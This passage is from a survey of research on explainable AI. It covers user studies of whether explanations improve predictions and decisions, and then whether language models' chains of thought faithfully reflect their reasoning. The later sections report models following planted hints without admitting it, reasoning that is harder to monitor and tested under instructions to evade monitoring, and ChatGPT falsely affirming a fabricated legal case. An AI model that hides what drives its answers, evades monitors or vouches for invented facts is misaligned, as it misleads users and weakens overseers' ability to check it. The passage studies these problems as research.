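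The third experiment did not show the same effect. Participants had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, which may have made them notice the odd apartments or given them their own estimates to rely on. In the fourth experiment, nobody made an estimate beforehand, and the effect returned, with people who saw the formula correcting the model less. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

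This result is the clearest evidence of misuse in these studies. The formula was exact and contained the relevant fact, so the result can't be due to a bad score or a bad explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, and the effect of the message fits this hypothesis. No measure of faithfulness could have predicted the result, but a cognitive model of the user that included attention might have.

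### Feeling that one understands

If technical scores are unreliable, an easy alternative is to ask people whether an explanation is good. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal compared such ratings with how well people could predict a model's output. Thirty-two undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics made 2,166 predictions about two classifiers. One classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other classified people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

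The students first made predictions without explanations, then again after seeing explanations from one of five methods. LIME raised accuracy on the income task by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. A method that shows a similar known case raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by about 10 points, from 63%. None of the other improvements was statistically significant. The study reports 20 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. With so few students, the study could also have missed real benefits.

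The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 according to whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict the students' accuracy. On film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 points. LIME got the highest average rating on that task but improved accuracy by only 1 point. On the income task, a combination of several methods got the second-highest rating and improved accuracy by 0.3 points.

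A student might understand an explanation correctly and still predict the model's answer wrongly, as one film review shows. The classifier labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and students had to predict its answer after three words were changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". One method's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive answer, which doesn't reveal what happens without it. LIME gave all three words tiny weights, which suggested that changing them would make no difference. The answer changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 predictions were right. The explanations were at fault in this case, but the overall results can't show how often that happened.

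Given the illusion of explanatory depth, which Chromik and colleagues examined in XAI in 2021, psychologists would expect how well people think they understand a model to differ from how well they do when tested. People can also feel more confident in a model without relying on it more. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula said they were more confident in the model than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, but they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence was small, and it was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

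### Finding faulty models

Developers often want explanations to find out whether a model relies on something it shouldn't. In the wolf experiment, people who saw the maps got better at predicting a classifier that relied on the background. But Nguyen and colleagues mention work by Adebayo and colleagues in which people given attribution maps to debug models relied heavily on the predicted labels instead. They may have misused the maps, or the maps may have been too uninformative to use. Sixt and colleagues (2022) generated artificial data so that they knew which features biased a classifier. Colin and colleagues report that, in this study, counterfactual and concept-based explanations did not help people find those features any better than having no explanation.

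When researchers plant the fault themselves, they know the correct answer and can test an explanation without asking a reader to interpret it. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) describes an experiment with written reviews that had random labels. The researchers changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. A network learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. People sometimes explain such a network by its *attention*, the weights it gives to different words as it processes a text. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention, so attention was a bad explanation of this network's predictions.

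### Counting the reader's steps

Some technical scores track what people can do with a model. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output for an input, and then again after a small change to the input. The score was the number of operations needed to run the model. For the lender's formula, that would be roughly three multiplications, a subtraction, an addition and a comparison with 0. People's accuracy fell as the number of operations rose.

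This score measures how much work the reader has to do, and the similarity measure in the fox study also concerns what a reader can see. Faithfulness scores measure how well an explanation matches the system, so it isn't surprising that they predict people's performance less well. A supporter of a model-level account could fairly say that they were never meant to predict performance, but then a high faithfulness score can't support a claim that people will understand the system. An operation count works only for models small enough to run by hand, and it doesn't show whether an explanation of a larger system is true.

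### How many papers test their claims on people?

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on XAI. Of these, 253 had phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in their titles or abstracts. Three people assessed each of the 253 papers: 128 included a test of the method on people, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic. The 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254, which is the figure behind the title.

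That figure is a minimum, because the researchers did not check the other 18,001 papers for human studies. Their search terms also leave out the common phrase "user study". For example, the preprint on apartment prices reports experiments with 3,800 people, but its abstract contains none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which evaluated explanations with users. The two samples differ, so neither figure gives the share for the whole field, but by both counts most papers did not test explanations with users.

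Some of the existing tests would not reveal much. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation.

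## Do explanations improve decisions, and do psychologically designed ones do better?

Many of the experiments so far tested whether people could predict an AI system's answers. A bank employee advised by a loan program must instead make the right decision about each applicant, whatever the program recommends. AI advice usually helps people make decisions like this, but explaining the advice adds little on average. Some designs based on psychology have done better, and the clearest successes came from changing how much effort people put into checking the advice.

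### When to follow advice

*Appropriate reliance* means following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose the program recommends approval or refusal for 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. An employee who accepts every recommendation also gets 80 right. An employee who rejects only the program's errors gets all 100 right, because there are just two options. Most people will fall somewhere in between:

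| Employee | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Trusting | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| Sceptical | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Rejects only errors | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The trusting employee accepts 16 of the program's errors and the sceptical one accepts 8, but both make 84 right decisions. If an explanation turned a sceptical employee into a trusting one, researchers could not detect the change from overall accuracy.

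To do better than the program, an employee must reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. There are four times as many right ones, so the employee must reject wrong recommendations at more than four times the rate at which they reject right ones. The sceptical employee does this, rejecting 60% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones.

If the sceptical employee would get 75 right without help, 84 is better than either the employee or the program could do alone. Researchers call this *complementary performance* or *human-AI synergy*. With 78 right, the employee would still do better than without help, but the bank would get better decisions from the program alone.

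Researchers can measure reliance more directly by asking for a decision before and after the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures how often people switch to the AI's answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their own answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong. When the person and the AI agree from the start, we can't tell whether the person relied on the AI. Trust ratings can't replace these measures, because people can trust a system that is misleading them. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore separates measures of appropriate reliance from measures of trust and of how often people follow advice.

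### Giving people a chance to beat the AI

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in these experiments was usually much better at the task than the people it advised. In one, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The model also did better alone in the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, where its average error was $200,000, compared with $232,000 for people using it. When the AI is that much better, an explanation can raise accuracy just by making people accept more of the AI's advice.

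Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their experiments involved 1,626 people and three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. People judging reviews earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by always agreeing with the AI.

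Everyone who got advice also saw how confident the AI was, and some people also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported an answer, and for the logic questions it was a short argument. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the advice and confidence score, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words behind the AI's answer. People with AI advice did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but none of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over the advice and confidence score.

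On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answers improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong. Most people found the AI's mistakes on that task easy to spot, and Bansal and colleagues think this may have taught them to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried "adaptive" explanations, which gave the case for both answers when the AI was less confident than usual. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. This may be because the AI's less confident advice was still mostly right. Each set had 25 reviews with less confident advice, and the AI answered 18 of them correctly. Someone who rejected all of that advice would have got 7 right instead of 18.

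Explanations from a human expert did no better. For the reviews, one of the researchers picked a convincing phrase for each answer. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these phrases in the adaptive format said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only a confidence score, but their accuracy was not significantly higher. These phrases support an answer without describing how the AI reached it. Their failure is a reason to doubt persuasive explanations, but it is not evidence about whether a cognitive model of the AI system would help people decide.

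### Pooling the experiments

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. To put different tasks on one scale, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. On the beer reviews the standard deviation was 5 or 6 percentage points, so a standardised difference of 0.1 would be about half a percentage point, or one extra right answer in 200.

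Two meta-analyses measure what explanations add to AI advice. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) included nine articles on studies with a classification task, a measure of accuracy and different participants in each condition. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) applied similar rules to a larger literature and included 27 articles. It also excluded studies in which people predicted the AI's answers instead of making their own decisions.

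Two more meta-analyses compare people working with AI to people or AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, each of which had to report the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) presents a self-updating meta-analysis of experiments with generative AI, with results from 420 papers that AI agents found, read and analysed.

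| Comparison | Meta-analysis | Effects | Standardised difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | Schemmer and colleagues | 11 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| | Haag | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| Explained advice against no advice | Schemmer and colleagues | 33 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| | Haag | 38 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Person with AI against person alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 370 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
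| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 1,955 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 370 | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
| | Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 171 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

People clearly make better decisions with AI advice than without it, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the advice rather than the explanations. Even the small benefit of explanations that Haag found may be an overestimate. The estimated effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which was not significantly different from zero. One source of risk was excluding participants after assigning them to groups. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

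Even with an average effect near zero, explanations may help in some settings and do harm in others. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. The worst result in their sample came from an experiment in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020), in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend and the explanations were decision rules. Overall, Alufaisan and Marusich found that people could tell to some extent when the AI was right, and that explanations made no significant difference to this.

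The two meta-analyses also define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues count a confidence score as an explanation, while Haag treats advice with a confidence score as unexplained. This matters because a confidence score is easy to provide and was as useful as any explanation in Bansal and colleagues' experiments.

In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without explanations, though this is less direct evidence because the experiments also differed in other ways. Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.54. One research group used the same design for several tasks, with an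 AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when to trust the AI. If so, to help people who are worse than the AI, an explanation would have to supply some of the knowledge they lack.

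The 2026 analysis seems more favourable to explanations. People improved more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave explanations. But because the comparison is with people who had no AI, the larger improvement may have come from better advice in those experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues describe such analyses as exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. They checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

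*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a better way to measure the effects of an AI's prediction and its explanation separately. Participants see the prediction first and then the explanation while making the same decision.

### Predicting the AI is a different job

Prediction tasks are popular partly because researchers expect that if an explanation helps people predict an AI's answers, it will also help them make decisions. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this expectation with photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients, and was right 75% of the time.

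The AI had two ways of explaining itself. It either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In another, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's advice with both kinds of explanation:

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the AI's answer* | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
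| Share of people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| *Making their own decision* | | |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Share of people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

Nothing in the prediction task's results suggested that showing similar meals would help people catch the AI's errors. Asking people which explanation they preferred after they had made decisions would have been misleading, since most chose ingredients, with which they caught fewer errors. The difference is also hard to see in overall accuracy. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, these figures give an overall accuracy of about 74% for similar meals and 73% for ingredients.

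Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the prediction task demands more attention than the decision task. People can't predict the AI without studying its explanation, but they can make a decision without reading it. When 11 people thought aloud while making decisions, which probably made them pay more attention, 8 preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. This sample is very small, and the main experiments tested only two kinds of explanation on one topic. Those experiments show that results from prediction tasks don't always carry over to decisions, but not how often they do.

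This is a problem for cognitive models of the user such as CoAX and CoXAM. The studies that introduced them did not test them on people making their own decisions, who may pay much less attention to the explanation than the models assume.

The meal experiment also found that people were right more often with explained advice (74%) than with unexplained advice (68%), unlike most studies in the meta-analyses. But only 19 people got unexplained advice, and the statistical test seems to have treated all 2,016 answers as independent, though they came from 84 people. That makes a chance difference more likely to look significant. Even with explanations, people did no better than if they had always accepted the AI's advice.

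### The effort of checking

If people ignore explanations because reading them is hard work, designers may be able to use psychology to make them easier to read. But better decisions with a psychologically designed explanation support the psychological account only if the comparison group had the same information. Otherwise, people may have decided better just because they knew more.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos (2022) treats *overreliance*, or agreeing with an AI when it is wrong, as the result of a choice in which people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of engaging with the task against those of relying on the AI.

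Suppose an employee earns 10 cents for each right decision, and the program is right 80% of the time. Accepting its advice earns 8 cents per case on average. If checking the advice always reveals whether it is right, checking earns 10 cents, or 2 cents more. If the effort of checking is equivalent to losing 3 cents, the employee will accept the advice without checking it. An explanation that reduces the effort to the equivalent of 1 cent makes checking worthwhile. Doubling the pay also makes checking worthwhile, because checking then earns 4 cents more than accepting the advice.

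Vasconcelos tested this account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Overreliance depended on the difficulty of the task and the explanation, and on how much money people could earn. In some conditions, explanations reduced overreliance. These results could help explain the near-zero averages in the meta-analyses, because people have little reason to read an explanation that takes as much effort to check as the task takes to do.

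Paying people more gives them no information about the maze, so the result about money is good evidence that effort and reward affect how people use advice. Comparing explained with unexplained advice doesn't meet the condition of equal information, because an explanation can contain part of the solution.

Another approach is to prompt people to think analytically even when they wouldn't choose to. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a later study by Buçinca's group, tested system features that do this, called "cognitive forcing functions", such as asking people for their own decision before showing them the AI's. The study found that these features reduced overreliance on the AI more than simply showing explanations did.

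Asking people to decide first changes when they see the advice and explanation, but not what these contain. Any benefit therefore can't come from extra information about the case and must involve how people think. Such a benefit supports the psychological account's claim that the same explanation can succeed or fail depending on what the reader does with it. It is weaker support for designing the explanation's content around psychology, because the benefit doesn't require changing the content.

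Cognitive forcing has drawbacks. Participants tended to trust and like a system less when it improved their performance. People with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy thinking hard, benefited more than others, so the prompts may be least helpful to those most inclined to accept advice without examining it. Reducing overreliance also doesn't guarantee better decisions overall. The sceptical employee accepts fewer of the program's errors than the trusting one but also rejects eight good recommendations, so both end up with the same total.

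### Anticipating the user's mistake

Miller argued that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. An AI system that explains its advice usually has no information about which alternative the user has in mind. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) proposes predicting what a person would probably choose, then explaining how the AI's choice differs.

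Suppose an applicant has income 5, debt 3 and no savings. The lender's formula gives 10 − 9 + 0 = 1, so it recommends approval. An ordinary explanation might be "Approve, because income is high". If the employee tends to refuse anyone with a debt of 3, a contrastive explanation could be "You may want to refuse because of the debt, but this income is high enough to outweigh it".

In an experiment with 628 people, contrastive explanations improved people's ability to make decisions on their own more than "unilateral" explanations, which only justify the AI's choice, and accuracy was no worse. This benefit is separate from making better decisions with the AI's help, and it would not show up in the meta-analyses of accuracy. Haag, for example, excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after a task, to prepare them for the next one. Independent skill matters to a bank that wants its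 employees to notice when the AI is wrong.

It is less clear that the psychological design caused the improvement. In the loan example, the contrastive explanation mentions the debt and the unilateral one doesn't, so an employee who reads the contrastive one learns more about how the program works. Comparing the two kinds of explanation can't separate the effect of this extra information from the effect of anticipating the user's mistake.

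Supporters of the psychological account could fairly object that psychology is meant to guide what an explanation includes. A stricter test could account for this. In a task with several options, one group could get explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the user's own likely choice, while a second group gets explanations of the same length and form that contrast it with a random option. If the first group learned more, the benefit would come from knowing something about the user.

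Comparisons between counterfactual and causal explanations have a similar problem. *Features of Explainability* (2022) compared the two using an AI's judgements about whether people were over the alcohol limit. One counterfactual explanation was that if John had drunk 3 units instead of 4, he would have been under the limit. The matching causal explanation was that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. Only the counterfactual shows that 3 units would have been few enough. This extra fact could help people predict the AI's answers even if they don't find counterfactuals more natural. Adding it to the causal explanation would make the comparison fairer.

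There is little sign so far that counterfactual explanations improve decisions more than other types do. Haag's pooled estimate of their effect, compared with unexplained advice, is −0.02 (95% interval −0.26 to 0.21). The estimates are 0.11 for feature attributions and 0.07 for explanations that use examples, and the differences between the three are not statistically significant. Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the task, so the same type may help with one task and hinder another.

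### Known findings or formal models?

The designs that worked needed fairly little theory. Thinking prompts rely on the well-known finding that people avoid mental effort when they can. The contrastive explanations needed a prediction of what a person would choose, but a program could predict this from other people's past choices, without a cognitive model of how anyone reasons.

Vasconcelos's account comes closest to a formal model. It involves the same kind of trade-off as CoXAM, in which simulated people weigh accuracy against time. But a designer doesn't need the equations to expect that people will check advice more often when checking is easy or the reward is high. The equations would be useful for deciding whether to make a change with opposing effects, such as a longer explanation that reveals more errors but that fewer people will read. The designer would need to estimate how many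 readers the extra length would lose, and couldn't get that number from general findings about effort.

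## When language models explain themselves

A language model can explain any answer it gives, at any length and in any style. Its training text is full of people explaining decisions, so it can easily write the kind of explanation Miller describes, with one or two causes and a contrast with the alternative. A model can learn to write such text without describing its own computation, but many researchers treat the text as a description of that computation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that, of 1,000 recent papers that used models' written reasoning, 244 also regarded it as a way to make the models interpretable.

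### Before or after the answer

Some explanations come after the answer. These *post-hoc* explanations can't have influenced the answer, so at best they correctly describe something that has already happened. In other cases the model first writes out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*. This text can influence the answer, because everything the model has written so far affects what it writes next. *Reasoning models* are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before responding. Their response may include a further explanation, and users may see only the response.

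A chain of thought doesn't always influence the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect varied substantially between tasks. Where the answer stayed the same, it presumably hadn't depended on the text.

### Planting a hint

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model, which approves an application. An employee adds a note to the file, "The branch manager thinks we should refuse", and runs the model again. This time it refuses and explains that the applicant's debt is too high. If the model always gives the same answer to the same file, the note must have caused the refusal, but it doesn't appear in the explanation.

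Turpin and colleagues ran the first well-known tests of this kind in 2023. They gave models cues, for example by attributing an answer to an expert or arranging the answers to sample questions in a pattern. The models followed these cues without mentioning them in their chains of thought. Reasoning models acknowledge such cues more often. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) told models that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When this changed the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model without the reasoning training.

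Young tested twelve reasoning models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints that all pointed to the same wrong answer. The hints included a reference to a Stanford professor, a claim that the model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation, and a statement that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 40% to 90% across models, with no strong relationship to model size. Models acknowledged the answer-key hint 79% of the time, but the earlier-conversation hint only 36% of the time.

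Some of those switches may have been chance, since each model answered only once under each condition. Young's sixth hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, yet 186 answers switched to it. If chance caused as many switches with the earlier-conversation hint, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in which that hint seemed to work, and a faithful explanation of those chance switches wouldn't mention the hint.

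The measured rate also depends heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 has four different scores:

| Test of DeepSeek-R1 | Cases in which it acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 study with six kinds of hint | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young, with one language model as judge | 75% |
| Young, with a phrase search and then a panel of judges | 95% |

Young suggests that the first score is lower than the third partly because the Anthropic study used less explicit hints. The last two scores come from the same answers. The phrase search counted any mention of the hint, whereas the single judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. If a model wrote "the professor thinks B, but let me work it out" and then arrived at B, the phrase search could count the answer while the judge rejected it. This may be why the two methods disagreed most about the professor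 hint, with rates of 97% and 54%. They also ranked the twelve models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first on one measure and seventh on the other.

Users who see only the response will learn less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. But the prompt asked them only to select one answer, so some responses may have been too short to mention the hint.

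### What silence proves

Judging an explanation by whether it mentions a hint may be too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that this test assumes a model's computation can be neatly written out as a sequence of steps. Any short account will omit something, which is a good reason not to call every omission a lie. But an omission can still mislead. Someone who reads only "the debt is too high" will expect the lender's model to refuse the same application without the manager's note, when in fact the model approved it.

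Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes models that give the same answer to opposite questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For instance, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. The two sets of reasons can't both be what determined its answers. In this study too, reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

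Experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, suggest that chains of thought might contain enough information for developers to spot dangerous behaviour, even without complete faithfulness. METR recommends thinking of a chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, not as a story about how the model thinks. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to copy an answer from a hint, but it may need one to plan something complicated. If so, hint tests underestimate how much chains of thought would reveal about harder tasks.

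That advantage could shrink as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what the model can do more than what it usually does.

### A sandwich in Casablanca

Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this test, called counterfactual simulation, to explanations that language models wrote. When asked "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?", GPT-4 answered yes. It explained that a BLT contains bacon and that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork.

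The changed question was whether it is hard to find pork belly in Casablanca. A reader of the explanation would expect another yes. GPT-4 answered no, so the explanation scored 0 on this question, although its facts were correct. To score an explanation over several changed questions, Chen and colleagues kept those whose answers a reader could infer from it, and calculated:

precision = answers that match the reader's inference / answers the reader could infer

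If the reader could infer the answers to five changed questions, and GPT-4's answers matched four, the precision would be 4/5 = 80%. Chen and colleagues found the same average for questions like this. Precision was similar whether GPT-4 explained itself before answering (81%) or afterwards (84%). It was also almost uncorrelated (about 0.01) with people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were, although the raters agreed with one another moderately well. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

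Precision gives an explanation credit for answers that a reader would have guessed without it, so later researchers measure the gain in accuracy instead. If the reader would have got three of the five right anyway, the explanation raised accuracy from 60% to 80%. The most it could have done was remove the remaining 40% of errors, and it removed half of them:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without) = (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

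The hint test is closely related to this one. Deleting the branch manager's note changes the input, and the explanation fails because it leads readers to predict the wrong answer.

### Explanations that help with prediction

The strongest evidence in favour of self-explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They point out that hint tests become less informative as models improve, because fewer hints change the models' answers. They instead gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, descriptions based mostly on real records, for example of medical patients. A model might predict whether a patient had heart disease and explain its prediction. Five other language models then predicted, with and without the explanation, the original model's answer for a second patient who differed from the first in at most two respects.

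Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictors' accuracy, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and the normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. The result held when the predictors saw a model's chain of thought instead of its explanation for the user. But the benefit depended on the subject, with an average normalised gain of 43% for diabetes and only 6% for moral dilemmas.

An explanation can be helpful without drawing on self-knowledge. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. So a model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about it that another model can't supply. But explanations from other models still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Perhaps models with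 similar training use similar criteria, so one model can describe another's criteria without any access to it.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although the same principle implied going straight on again.

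### More confidence than accuracy

The predictors in that study were programs, and people seem to gain less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to changed yes-or-no questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without its explanations and 63.4% with them. The difference, 14 predictions out of 700, could be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

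Participants did well when an explanation stated a rule needed for the changed question. Some participants focused instead on a persuasive detail. Hong and Roth give the example of a participant whom an explanation led from a correct prediction to a wrong one. The explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger.

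In the wider experiment, explanations improved the predictions of a weaker language model by about 30 percentage points and those of a stronger one by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. We therefore can't use results from simulated readers, including Mayne and colleagues', to determine how much explanations would help people.

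Explanations can also make people too confident that an answer is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran experiments in which 301 people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. People tended to overestimate this probability when they read the models' normal explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

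The same experiments suggest a remedy. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these partly track whether it is right, but its text usually doesn't convey them. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the probability, so that an uncertain answer began with an expression of doubt, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement came from conveying the model's probabilities, which psychology alone couldn't have supplied.

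*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. People followed Theta's answers more often when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong. Links to sources led people to follow more of the correct answers, though by less than explanations did, and fewer of the wrong ones. People were less likely to follow a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers did so.

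The two experiments show effects of length and supporting detail, but neither varied how fluent a text was while holding everything else constant. Kim and colleagues mention fluency only as one cue that people may use instead of checking the content. The explanations in both experiments argued that an answer was correct. An accurate account of how the model reached that answer would be a different text and might not have the same effects.

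### "Exoplanations"

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reasons a model gives for its answers do not explain the model at all. When someone asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. Explaining the first run would require facts about it, such as which weights and internal activity produced the answer. Sarkar thinks the model has no access to these facts, so its text can't reflect them. Requesting the answer and the explanation together may improve the answer, but it doesn't give the model this access. He calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

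Sarkar illustrates the danger with New York lawyers who submitted a legal brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. Sarkar proposes that, when asked for an explanation, a model should say that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against its answer. He thinks such arguments can help people think critically, as long as nobody mistakes them for an account of how the model reached its answer.

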